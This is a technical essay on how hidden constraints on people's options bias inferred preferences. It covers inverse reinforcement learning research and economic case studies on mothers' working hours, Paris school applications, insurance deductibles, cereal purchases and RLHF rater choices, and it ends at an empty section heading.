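If a canteen never serves fish, the gap in its records is obvious. A constraint is harder to notice when it removes an option for only some people, because the option still appears in the data, though less often than people would like.

Suppose people choose among three jobs. Job A pays well and has flexible hours, job B only pays well, and job C only has flexible hours. Everyone values good pay at 2 and flexible hours at 1, so the jobs have utilities of 3, 2 and 1. But job A requires a licence that half of the people happen not to have. Under Boltzmann choice, these are the shares that choose each job:

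| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the licence | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| People without it | – | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Everyone | 33.3% | 48.8% | 17.9% |

An observer who doesn't know about the licence takes the bottom row as everyone's free choice. The logarithm of 48.8/33.3 is 0.38, so B seems better than A by 0.38, when A is really better by 1. The observer still correctly infers that B is better than C by 1, the logarithm of 48.8/17.9.

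The licence halves A's share and sends the people who cannot have it to B and C, whose shares both roughly double. The odds of B against A therefore rise almost fourfold, and the logarithm of that increase is 1.38, the size of the error. In general,

error = ln(1 + (people without the licence / people with it) / (share of licence holders who choose another job)).

The error is larger for a popular option, because more people must choose something else when it is unavailable. In this example, the ranking of A and B reverses once about 37 per cent of people lack the licence. Even if every licence holder took job A, the observer would infer that A was better than B by only 0.31, because half of the people would still be in the other two jobs.

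### How the error spreads

IRL methods usually infer a value for each feature of an option and add the values up. This observer would estimate one weight for good pay and another for flexible hours. A and B differ only in flexible hours, so the weight on flexible hours is −0.38. A and C differ only in pay, so the weight on good pay is 0.62. Both weights are 1.38 too low, and the observer wrongly concludes that people dislike flexible hours.

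These weights reproduce the shares in the bottom row exactly, so the observer cannot tell from those shares that the weights will mispredict other choices. Suppose people choose between job C and a new job D, which has neither attraction, and neither job requires a licence. About 73 per cent would choose C, but the fitted weights predict 41 per cent.

If D had been among the original jobs, the observer would have had some warning. No pair of weights fits all four shares, because A is less popular than B and C together imply. But the observer could still attribute this to taste by supposing that good pay and flexible hours are worth less together than separately.

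This error differs from the one that wage floors cause, in which extra hiring leads to an overestimate. Job B also attracts more people because A is closed to some of them, but its estimated utility falls from 2 to 0.62. The observer overrates B only relative to A. Most of the harm arises because A shares features with other jobs, so the mistake spreads to choices that the constraint never affected.

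### When availability depends on taste

The comparison of B with C is still accurate for two reasons. First, under Boltzmann choice, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Second, having the licence is unrelated to people's tastes. If people who liked flexible hours were less likely to have it, the people in jobs B and C would be a biased sample, and this comparison would be wrong too.

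*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) illustrates the problem with pets. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog with probability 1/4, and the rest are dog people, who choose one with probability 3/4. Everyone is offered a cat and a dog, and some people are also offered a fish. The fish doesn't change anyone's choice between a cat and a dog, but three quarters of dog people are offered it, compared with a quarter of cat people. As a result, 70 per cent of people offered a fish choose a dog, compared with 50 per cent of those who aren't. An observer who didn't know about the two groups would conclude that fish make dogs more attractive. If everyone had the same options, 62.5 per cent would choose a dog, with or without the fish.

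Tomlinson and colleagues also prove that this kind of sorting can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, even if every individual has stable preferences and follows the Boltzmann formula. An observer therefore can't conclude from the choice probabilities alone that people are inconsistent, or that they had the options the observer assumes.

Economists have known about this problem for decades. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) notes that the most common response is to assume, often implicitly, that everyone could choose every feasible option. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) found that, for real shoppers, dropping this assumption changed even the estimated ranking of brands.

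### Five kinds of mistake about the options

An option can also be unavailable because a person never notices it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but she overlooks its dull packaging. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

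To interpret a person's choice, a robot needs a list of what she could have chosen. If she picks something not on the list, the robot can tell that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues study the mistakes in the list that the robot can't detect this way. They classify these mistakes by whether the person could have chosen the best option, and by whether the list leaves out available options, includes unavailable ones, or both.

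They tested each class on four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares. A simulated person starts in the top left corner and has up to 35 moves to reach a goal in the bottom right. Squares contain varying amounts of lava. The robot is told that the goal is worth 2, but not how much she minds lava or each move.

For each grid, the researchers listed every route that would be best under some combination of these weights. They drew the person's real options and the robot's list at random from those routes six times per class, for a total of 24 cases per class across the four grids. The person took the best route open to her. The robot saw that route and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, once with the correct list and once with the wrong one.

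The researchers called the robot overconfident if the wrong list made its beliefs more concentrated than the correct list did, and underconfident if the wrong list made them more spread out. They also measured regret, the true reward the robot loses by planning with beliefs from the wrong list. Regret is negative if the wrong list happens to lead to a better plan.

| Class | Could she choose the best option? | Mistake in the robot's list | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
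|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Includes unavailable options | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Both | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Includes unavailable options | Underconfident | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Both | No clear direction | 2.06 |

There is no class B1. If she can't choose the best option, it can only come from the robot's list, so that list includes an option she doesn't have.

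The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The means depend on a few bad cases. In class B3, the worst case had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of the class's mean of 2.06. With only 24 cases, that mean has a standard error of about 1.3. The results are therefore stronger evidence that very bad cases occur in B3 than of how often they occur.

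### Where a hidden constraint belongs

A hidden constraint makes some options unavailable to the person, but the robot still counts them as available. If the constraint removes the best option, it binds, and the robot's mistake belongs to class B2. If the best option remains available, the constraint is slack for someone who always picks the best, and the mistake belongs to class A2.

In the slack case, the robot wrongly believes that she turned down the closed options, but its inference about her preferences is true because she would have turned them down if she had been offered them. This is how a wrong list can help. In the binding case, the robot wrongly concludes that she prefers her choice to a closed option she would have taken if it had been open.

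Freedman and colleagues illustrate B2 with a fifth grid, where the person considers only routes that end at the goal, since people tend to think a goal is where you stop. The robot's list includes one more route, which avoids the lava altogether but never reaches the goal. When the person takes a long route through some lava, the robot infers that she passed up the chance to avoid it. The regret is 0.67, about three times the average for B2, because of a single route that she never considered.

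The robot can learn the opposite of the truth when the person's choice is the worst option on its list. Suppose someone without the licence chooses job B over job C, and the robot thinks she was choosing between A and B. A and B differ only in flexible hours, so the robot infers that she dislikes flexible hours and learns nothing about pay. In class B2, the robot's list would also include job C, and it would correctly infer from her choice of B over C that she values good pay more than flexible hours. A robot in class B2 always gets some correct evidence like this if the person had at least two options, but a robot in class B3 may get none.

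### Why the mistakes can cancel out

The average regrets of A1 and A2 are equal and opposite because of a symmetry that Freedman and colleagues prove for any two lists from which the person would make the same choice. If the first list is the true one and the robot believes the second, its regret is the reward it would have earned with the first list minus the reward it earns with the second. If the second is true and the robot believes the first, the two rewards swap places and the regret changes sign. So if the two lists are equally likely to be the true one, the expected regret is zero.

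This theorem gives little reassurance about hidden constraints. An observer who overlooks a constraint always thinks the person had more options than they did, never fewer, so the two cases are not equally likely. A binding constraint also changes what the person chooses, which violates the other condition. Freedman and colleagues themselves say that drawing the lists at random is unrealistic.

### Whether to assume too many options or too few

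Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options, since including too many can be harmless and B3 is much worse. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a short list. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee, but isn't skilled enough to avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. If the robot assumes she could have kept the cup upright, it infers that she wants it to spill the coffee.

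Jonnavittula and Losey prove that if a person always makes her best choice, a robot whose list of her options is too long becomes overconfident and can become certain of the wrong reward. A robot whose list is too short at worst learns nothing. This seems to contradict the grid experiments, where class A2 robots were underconfident even though their lists were too long.

A smaller example can produce both results. A robot thinks it equally likely that a guest likes sugar, dislikes it or doesn't care. Each lump adds 1 to her utility if she likes sugar and subtracts 1 if she dislikes it. Her host allows at most one lump per cup, and she takes one. The table shows what the robot then believes if it knows the limit, and if it thinks she could have had two lumps.

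| The robot's assumptions | Likes sugar | Doesn't care | Dislikes sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice, one lump allowed | 48.7% | 33.3% | 17.9% |
| Boltzmann choice, two lumps allowed | 29.7% | 40.5% | 29.7% |
| No mistakes, one lump allowed | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| No mistakes, two lumps allowed | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the robot allows for mistakes, the imaginary second lump makes it less sure what she wants. If it assumes she never makes mistakes, it becomes certain that she doesn't care, since otherwise she would have taken two lumps or none. Mistakes probably don't fully explain the disagreement, because Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations included people who make them, and robots with long lists were still overconfident. It also matters which extra options the list contains.

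A robot that is underconfident after one cup can still become confident of the wrong answer later. Suppose the guest drinks 20 cups and takes a lump in 15 of them, about what Boltzmann choice predicts for someone who likes sugar. A robot that knows the limit is then 93 per cent sure that she likes sugar, while one that doesn't know it puts the chance at about 1 in 94,000.

Waiting for people to reveal their options is slow because they seldom demonstrate bad ones. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a fairly reliable person who can either tilt a cup or turn it over. After 50 demonstrations, the chance that she has turned it over even once is at most 29 per cent. In their study with ten students, robots that assumed shorter lists of options came closer to what the students wanted than one that assumed any movement was possible.

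A short list of options is safe only if the person really had every option on it. An observer who drops job A and compares only B with C will learn that good pay is worth 1 more than flexible hours, which is true but incomplete. If the observer instead drops C and keeps A, which was unavailable, the case falls in the worst class, B3.

### How wrong the model can be

An observer who is wrong about someone's options has the wrong model of how she chooses. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

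They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one. In the earlier example of potential shaping, 1 a year for staying in the city and 10 for leaving at once are worth the same only if the woman discounts each year by 10 per cent. If she discounts by 9 per cent, staying is worth 11.1, which creates a false preference of 1.1 for staying. The payments could also be 100 times as large, which would increase the false preference to 111.

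The same holds when the observer is wrong about what actions lead to. Suppose a bus takes a woman to the beach or into town, and she values the trip at 1. If the observer thinks both destinations are equally likely, a reward of 1 for each fits her behaviour, and so do 10,001 for the beach and −9,999 for the town. If the bus really goes to the beach 51 per cent of the time, the second pair of rewards makes the trip worth 201. A hidden constraint can cause this type of error. An observer who doesn't know about the licence thinks applying for job A leads to getting it, but for half of the applicants it does not.

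A third theorem covers small errors in the behaviour itself. Someone who very slightly prefers fish and someone who very slightly prefers soup both choose almost at random, so a tiny error in the recorded shares can reverse the inferred preference. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, proves that an observer who misjudges how noisy a person's choices are will still rank that person's options correctly. If the observer thinks the person is twice as consistent as she is, every inferred difference in utility is half its true size.

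These theorems show only that at least one bad case exists, and that case may be unrealistic. Hardly anyone values the beach at 10,001 and the town at −9,999, for example. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest limiting the rewards the observer considers, although the true reward then has to be within the limits. In a longer synthesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they leave environments with constraints to future work.

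### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct a case in which a tiny error in the model leads to a huge error in the reward, but only by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. They then prove that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

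The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones, given the true reward. The number c measures how sharply the likelihood of a choice falls as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value. The main condition, strong log-concavity, is that c is above zero everywhere. This roughly requires that raising the value of an option never makes a person less likely to choose it.

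The job example follows this rule over part of its range:

| People without the licence | Divergence | Error in each weight | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0024 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 1.38 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 1.05 | 5.7 | 65 |

The divergence and the squared error both grow about ninetyfold between the first two rows. An observer who overlooks a constraint that affects few people therefore makes a small mistake. Between the last two rows, the divergence grows less than fivefold and the squared error about seventeenfold. As an option becomes almost impossible to choose, larger and larger changes in its utility barely affect its share, so c approaches zero and the guarantee becomes useless. Overlooking the licence is also a large error in the model when half of the people lack it, so the reversed sign on flexible hours doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues.

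Hong and colleagues tested their result on simulated people who were short-sighted or thought they had more control than they did. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. But each test had only one unknown to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, so a mistake about one feature couldn't distort the value of another the way it does with the jobs. Skalse and Abate also object that the proof assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which IRL seldom has.

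*Human irrationality* (2021) compared how much inference suffers from people's biases with how much it suffers from getting those biases wrong. Inference was much worse when the observer assumed Boltzmann choice than when it knew the person's bias, and this difference far exceeded the differences between biases. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for her to take into account. The larger reward is effectively unavailable to her, but the observer infers that she rejected it.

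### Errors that more data removes and errors that it doesn't

Recent studies suggest that how long a mistake matters depends on what the observer gets wrong. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) considers an agent that is still finding out which of four options is best. An observer who was wrong about the agent's initial beliefs made the largest errors early on, and these generally shrank as the agent gained experience. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), a wrong model of the environment adds a term to the error bound, separate from the one for limited data. Overlooking the licence has a lasting effect of this kind.

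Even misjudging how noisy someone's choices are can matter when data are scarce. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one IRL method with several assumed noise levels and found that underestimating the demonstrator's rationality worked slightly better than overestimating it.

An observer could also try to learn how people choose instead of assuming a model. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a biased person's planning, and this sometimes inferred rewards better than a method that assumed the wrong model. However, the network planned so imprecisely that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning how the person planned. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks where the rewards are already known. In the licence example, the training data would have to include people who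 lacked the licence.

The remaining possibility is to assume less. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) points out that a more restrictive model reduces the error an observer can measure but may increase the error from a wrong model, which the observer can't measure. If the observer assumes that everyone could take job A, the estimated weight for flexible hours is exactly −0.38. Without any assumption about how many people could take it, the observer can conclude from the same shares only that the weight is at least −0.38.

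## How ignored constraints have biased estimates of what people want

The licence example used invented numbers, but economists have also estimated real people's preferences with two kinds of model, one that treats every option as open to everyone and one that allows for closed options. Nobody knows the true preferences of real mothers, students or drivers, so researchers can compare an estimate with the truth only in a simulation. With real data, the gap between the two estimates equals the bias only if the second model is right.

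### Working hours

Many jobs come with fixed hours, so a mother who would like to work 25 hours a week may have to choose between 17 and 36. In *Labour supply and taxation with restricted choices*, Beffy, Blundell and colleagues (2014) studied 11,458 British mothers surveyed between 1997 and 2002. The survey recorded how long each woman worked, but not what other hours she could have chosen.

The tax and benefit system shows that some of the working women had little choice over their hours. The state withdraws benefits as earnings rise, and over some ranges the withdrawal cancels out the extra pay. In one example from the paper, income is the same at any number of hours up to 16. Nobody who was free to choose would work 14 hours in that case, since a shorter week would bring in as much money and leave more free time. Yet 7.5 per cent of the working women had hours of this kind, and another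 4.5 per cent had hours that did not fit the estimated preferences. These two groups together faced an average marginal tax rate of 60 per cent, twice that of the other working women, and 54 per cent of them were single mothers, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

Beffy and colleagues built a model in which each woman draws two job offers at random and takes the better one or stays out of work. If both offers are for the same hours, she has no choice of hours. Suppose half of all offers are for 17 hours a week and half are for 36, and 80 per cent of women prefer 17. A quarter of the women get two offers of 17 hours, a quarter get two offers of 36, and the other half can choose. Then 65 per cent work 17 hours, and an observer who thinks they all had a choice will underestimate how many prefer the short week. If only 30 per cent of offers were for 17 hours, 43 per cent of women would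 work them, and the observer would conclude that most women prefer the long week.

The researchers measured how much the mothers' hours would respond to pay if they could work any hours they liked and taxes did not distort the choice. The median elasticity was 0.39 when the model ignored restricted offers and 0.49 when it allowed for them. Under their utility function, the elasticity is

(100 − h) / (φ × h),

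where h is weekly hours and φ (phi) measures how quickly extra free time loses its value. The estimate of φ is 6.27 without restricted offers and 5.49 with them. For a woman who works 30 hours, this gives elasticities of 0.37 and 0.43, a difference of 14 per cent. The medians differ by 26 per cent, probably because the two models calculate them at somewhat different hours.

The difference between the models changes direction once the actual tax and benefit rules are included. The median elasticity is then 0.24 in the model that ignores restricted offers and 0.21 in the one that allows for them. Beffy and colleagues call these results very similar. In either model, at least a quarter of the women would not work more hours after a 1 per cent pay rise, which limits how much the difference in estimated tastes can affect the results.

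Restricted offers make a much larger difference to who works at all. About 60 per cent of the mothers had jobs, and in the unrestricted model the other 40 per cent don't work because of their tastes and the costs of working. In the two-offer model, 78 per cent would work if they could choose their hours. Part of this difference arises because the models also give different estimates of how much households value extra money. Doubling a household's spending cuts the value of an extra pound by 59 per cent in the unrestricted model but by only 13 per cent in the two-offer model, so in the two-offer model a mother whose household is already comfortable has more reason to take a job.

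While the offers stay restricted, most women don't react to a small pay rise, but a few change their hours by a lot. The average elasticity is 0.40, compared with 1.34 when the same model lets them choose freely, although a few extreme responses strongly influence these averages. The restrictions therefore weaken the measured response, as they did for the employee on a 40-hour contract.

The two-offer model also reproduces the two peaks in British mothers' working hours, which the unrestricted model misses. This is limited evidence for the two-offer model, because it assumes a distribution of offers that can itself have two peaks. Employers may also offer those hours because many mothers want them. In that case, the model would treat an effect of mothers' preferences as a restriction on their choices.

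### School applications

Applicants to public high schools in Paris submit a ranked list of up to eight schools. A student's grades earn her between 400 and 600 points, and students from low-income families get another 300. Within a district, the system goes through students from most points to fewest and assigns each one to the highest school on her list that still has room. A school's cutoff is the number of points held by the last student it admits.

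Such lists may not show which schools a student likes most, because she can list only eight and may leave out a school she doesn't expect to get into. If she has 500 points and last year's cutoff at the best school was 560, listing it would probably waste one of her eight places. The order of the schools she does list should still reflect her preferences, because she can never gain by ranking a school she likes less above one she likes more.

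Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, examined 1,590 students who applied to the 11 high schools in the city's southern district in 2013. At the four most selective schools, almost every student whose points were above the cutoff had listed the school. Below the cutoff, the share who listed it fell quickly. That students with better grades may like selective schools more would not explain why the share starts to fall at the cutoff. This change at the cutoff remained when the researchers controlled for distance and for scores in a separate national exam that does not count towards the points. The students did not know the 2013 cutoffs when they applied, but the 2012 cutoffs were a good guide.

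The researchers then estimated preferences in three ways. The first assumes that students rank the schools on their lists truthfully and prefer every school they list to every school they leave out. The second ignores the lists and assumes that each student ended up at her favourite among the schools whose cutoffs she met. The third makes the same assumption as the second but also uses the order in which students ranked the schools they listed. The table shows how much a typical student values six of the schools, measured in the extra kilometres she would travel to attend each one instead of School 1.

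| School | Students who listed it | Lists taken as complete rankings | Admissions only | Admissions and order of listed schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School 3 | 14% | −2.12 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| School 8 | 39% | 1.59 | 4.46 | 4.27 |
| School 11 | 80% | 5.35 | 7.28 | 5.61 |
| School 9 | 83% | 6.84 | 7.77 | 6.57 |
| School 5 | 83% | 5.13 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| School 10 | 92% | 7.84 | 7.25 | 6.44 |

School 8's estimated value rises by almost 3 kilometres under both of the other methods, which don't treat the lists as complete rankings. The result is less clear for School 11, which has the best exam results and the highest cutoff. Its value rises by about 2 kilometres under one method and hardly at all under the other.

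About three quarters of the students who left out School 8 had enough points for it, so being out of reach cannot be the main reason they left it out. School 3 had empty places and would have taken anyone. A student who is confident of a place at a school she prefers does not need to list either. An observer who treats her list as complete will conclude that she likes School 3 less than every school on it. That may be true, but the observer will draw the same conclusion about an excellent school she left out because she had no chance of getting in.

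Treating the lists as complete rankings makes Schools 5 and 10 look better than they should. This may partly be due to School 1, which defines zero on the scale. Only 22 per cent of students listed it. If the method undervalues School 1, it overvalues every other school relative to it.

The method also makes students seem less sensitive to distance. Suppose a student can choose between two equally good schools, one of which is 2 kilometres closer. She would choose the closer one 66 per cent of the time according to the estimates from the lists, and 82 per cent of the time according to the estimates from admissions. When a student leaves out a nearby school because of its cutoff, the list-based method has to attribute this to an unusual personal taste, so tastes appear more random than they are.

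The estimates from the lists correctly predicted which school a student would attend in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 33 to 38 per cent for the other two methods. That comparison favours methods built around admissions, but the estimates from the lists also did worse at predicting how students ordered their top two choices. The average predicted probability of the observed order was 55 per cent under these estimates, against 60 to 62 per cent under the other two methods.

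Fack and colleagues could check the methods against students' true preferences only in a simulation, where 500 students applied to six schools and could list four. Just 39 per cent of the students submitted lists that fitted the first method's assumption, while almost all got their favourite school among those they qualified for. The most popular school had a true value of 2.50. Across 500 simulated rounds, the estimates of that value averaged 0.23 using the lists and 2.53 using admissions. The 95 per cent confidence intervals from the lists did not contain the true value of any school in any round.

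In the simulation, abler students valued good schools more, and the largest error was in the strength of this link. Its true value was 3.0, but the estimate from students' lists was 9.4, because weaker students left out good schools they could not enter and so appeared not to want them. In the Paris data, the different methods gave similar estimates of this link, so the error was probably much smaller there.

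A very small penalty is enough to discourage students from listing every school. In a second simulation, they could list all six, but each school after the first reduced their utility by a millionth of a unit. They listed 4.6 on average. The estimates from these lists were much better than in the first simulation but still too low. The estimate for the most popular school was 2.24.

### Car insurance

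A deductible is the part of each repair bill that the driver pays before the insurer pays the rest. A cautious driver chooses a low deductible and pays a higher premium for it. Economists can use these choices to estimate how much people dislike risk, and the estimates have often been implausibly high.

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* examines whether missing options could be responsible. Its data cover 111,890 American households that first bought collision cover from one insurer between 1998 and 2007. The company offered deductibles of $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000, but the records don't show which ones each household considered. A sales agent may have quoted only some of them. A household that could not find $1,000 after an accident might have ruled out the highest deductible, and one on a tight budget might have ruled out the lowest because it had the highest premium.

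The $200 deductible is a sign that many menus were incomplete. At this company, moving from $100 to $200 saved a household exactly as much as moving from $200 to $250. Suppose each move saves $6 a year and the household has a 9 per cent chance of an accident. The first move then costs $9 a year on average and the second costs $4.50, so both $100 and $250 are better than $200. Whatever the risk of an accident and the size of the two equal savings, at least one of $100 and $250 is as good as $200 for a household that doesn't mind risk. The same is true for nearly every household with a reasonable dislike of risk.

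Even so, 15.2 per cent of households chose $200, more than the 14.8 per cent who chose $100 or $250. Standard models of noisy choice cannot produce this pattern if everyone considers all five deductibles, but a model with incomplete menus can if $100 and $250 are missing often enough.

The paper concludes that at least 76 per cent of households must have considered fewer than five deductibles, far more than the 16.7 per cent whose choice was clearly not the best available. A household that wanted the $500 deductible would have chosen it whether or not $100 was on the menu, so its choice cannot show whether $100 was missing. To include such households, the paper assumes that the size of the menu is unrelated to how much a household dislikes risk. It also relies on how choices vary with prices and accident rates. In some comparisons, groups with higher prices and fewer accidents chose high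 deductibles less often than other groups, when they should have chosen them more often.

The effect on estimated risk aversion is less certain. The paper measures risk aversion by the risk premium, which is the amount above the average loss that someone would pay to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The average loss is $100, so someone with a risk premium of $50 would pay $150. Cohen and Einav's 2007 study of Israeli drivers, which assumed complete menus, implies an average risk premium of $267. The American data imply an average between $62 and $307 when the only assumption about missing deductibles is that each household considered at least three.

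Low risk aversion therefore fits the American choices, and at least a quarter of the households might not mind risk at all. But the older estimate of $267 also lies within the range, so the data do not show that it was too high. More precise estimates depend on assumptions about how the menus came about. The average premium would be about $116 if every menu of a given size was equally likely, although the data reject this model, and about $213 if each deductible had its own chance of appearing.

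The paper also treats a deductible that the agent never mentioned the same as one that the household heard about and forgot, and both affect estimated risk aversion in the same way. An insurer that wanted to help its customers would need to know which had happened, but could not tell from their choices.

### Cereal brands

Shoppers buy cereal much more often than car insurance, so their cereal purchases give more evidence about which options they consider. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* applies this idea to scanner records of American households' purchases. If a household switches back and forth between two brands for months, it probably considers only those two. The paper proves that as few as three purchases per household can be enough to recover both the choice sets (the options each household considers) and the preferences, as long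 as each household's choice set stays the same and there are not too many different sets.

A household that considers every brand but strongly prefers two of them would leave a similar record. The method distinguishes the two cases by assuming that a household buys each brand it considers with a probability of at least 1 per cent. It also needs a lot of data. In the harder of the paper's two simulations, with five brands and five choice sets, it identified all five sets correctly in 29 per cent of trials with 2,000 households and about 94 per cent with 50,000.

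The paper finds that choice sets vary widely among real households, that households with different choice sets also have different tastes, and that ignoring this biases estimates of how shoppers respond to prices. The easier of its two simulations illustrates how large such errors might be. Every household considers brand 1, and 20 per cent also consider brand 5. Households that consider both choose brand 5 four times as often as brand 1. But brand 1 has 54 per cent of the market and brand 5 has only 16 per cent, so ignoring choice sets reverses the brands' ranking, as it did for jobs A and B.

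Now suppose brand 5 cuts its price, which raises its utility by 0.5. Its share rises from 80 to 87 per cent among the households that consider it, but only from 16.0 to 17.4 per cent across the whole market. An observer who thinks everyone noticed the cut will estimate that it raised utility by 0.1, a fifth of the true figure. The observer mistakes the four in five households that could not respond to the price for households that do not care about money.

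### Clicks and ratings used to train AI systems

Recommender systems choose which films, posts or products a user sees, and they learn from logs of what people clicked. Users cannot click on a film that the service did not show them. Suppose a tenth of a service's users love documentaries and click on 30 per cent of those they see, while everyone else clicks on 5 per cent. All users click on 20 per cent of the thrillers they see. In 1,000 visits, the service shows a documentary to the 100 fans and a thriller to the other 900 users.

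The log contains 30 clicks on documentaries and 180 on thrillers, so thrillers seem six times as popular. An engineer might correct for how often the service showed each kind of film by dividing clicks by showings. Documentaries then seem one and a half times as popular as thrillers, because only documentary fans saw them. If everyone had seen both, thrillers would have been 2.7 times as popular. Counting clicks therefore underestimates how much people like documentaries, while dividing by showings without accounting for who saw each kind of film overestimates it.

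Developers of language models also pay people to compare pairs of answers, then fit a reward function to the results, usually with the Boltzmann formula. If the rater has to choose one of the two, her choice doesn't show whether either answer is good. Suppose she values one answer at −2 and the other at −3, where 0 is the value of no answer. Under that formula, she picks the first 73 per cent of the time, just as she would if the answers were worth 3 and 2. If she could also reject both, she would reject the bad pair 84 per cent of the time and the good pair 4 per cent of the time.

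Forcing a choice between two answers does not distort the difference between their scores. But if a developer uses those scores to decide whether the model should answer at all, the better of two harmful answers can be mistaken for a good one.

Raters must pick an answer even when they have no preference. Suppose they have none in 60 per cent of comparisons and settle these quickly by choosing the longer answer, while length makes no difference in the rest. The longer answer then wins 80 per cent of the time, and the fitted reward function assigns greater length a value of 1.39, although the raters don't care about length. Because they cannot report indifference, their choices look like a preference for long answers. This is one of the few cases in which preventing people from responding in one way makes them respond more in another.

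Guidelines also restrict raters. Suppose raters would prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one 73 per cent of the time, a difference in utility of 1, but their instructions are to favour tact. If they follow the instructions in 80 per cent of comparisons and their own taste in the rest, they choose the blunt answer 15 per cent of the time. A reward function fitted to these choices puts the blunt answer's utility 1.77 below the tactful one's. This estimate has the wrong sign if the developer wants to know what people like, but it is roughly right if the developer wants a model that follows the guidelines.

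The numbers in these examples are made up, so they indicate the direction of each error but not its size in real training data.

### Whether the errors follow one rule

The table compares the estimates from real data, and adds the earlier result for Portuguese firms.

| What the researchers estimated | What the first estimate ignores | Ignoring it | Allowing for it | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
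| Mothers' median hours elasticity, without tax distortions | Restricted job offers | 0.39 | 0.49 | Too low |
| The same elasticity under actual taxes | Restricted job offers | 0.24 | 0.21 | Slightly too high |
| Mothers who would work if they could choose their hours | Restricted job offers | 60% | 78% | Too low |
| Value of School 8 | Reasons for leaving schools off a list | 1.59 km | 4.46 km | Too low |
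| Value of School 5 | Reasons for leaving schools off a list | 5.13 km | 4.16 km | Too high |
| Average risk premium | Missing deductibles | $267, from Israeli data | $62 to $307 | Unknown |
| Labour supply elasticity to Portuguese firms | Wage floor | 5.84 | 5.11 | Too high |

These biases don't all run in the same direction, but an option usually looks less attractive than it is when people who wanted it could not have it. Jobs with convenient hours, selective schools and little-known cereals all fit this pattern. School 5 does not contradict it, because each school's estimate is relative to another school that the method may also undervalue.

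Estimates of how strongly people respond to a price, a wage or a distance tend to be too low, because the average includes people who could not respond. A wage floor instead makes estimates of the labour supply elasticity too high, because it shrinks the wage response, which is the denominator of the elasticity.

For a trait such as risk aversion, the direction of the bias depends on which options were missing. A driver who wanted a $1,000 deductible but was offered nothing above $500 looks more cautious than she is, and a driver who wanted $100 but was offered nothing below $250 looks less cautious. An economist who knows only that the menus were incomplete cannot tell which error is larger.

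## Ways to separate preferences from constraints

A woman walks to work around a park every day, although the path through it is shorter. The gate may be locked, or she may dislike the park. She takes the same route either way, so an observer who sees only these walks can't tell which explanation is right.

Whether a preference or a constraint explains a choice matters when something else changes, as it did for the observer who mistook the pool's limit for a weaker liking for swimming. If roadworks made the way round slightly worse, an observer who thought she was avoiding the park because she disliked it might send her through it, even though the gate is locked.

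Machine-learning researchers usually separate preferences from constraints by assuming that they already know one of the two. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), they take the constraints as known and infer the reward, while in inverse constrained reinforcement learning they take the reward as known and infer the constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers assume a known reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same behaviour. This assumption is reasonable for a delivery robot that has to reach an address quickly, but much less reasonable when the aim is to learn what people value, because the reward is then the unknown.

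To separate preferences from constraints, the observer needs evidence or assumptions beyond the choices themselves. They could study people who are free of the constraint, watch what happens when it changes, model how it works, or ask people about it. If these methods don't give a single answer, the observer can still report a range of answers.

### Inferring a constraint from a known goal

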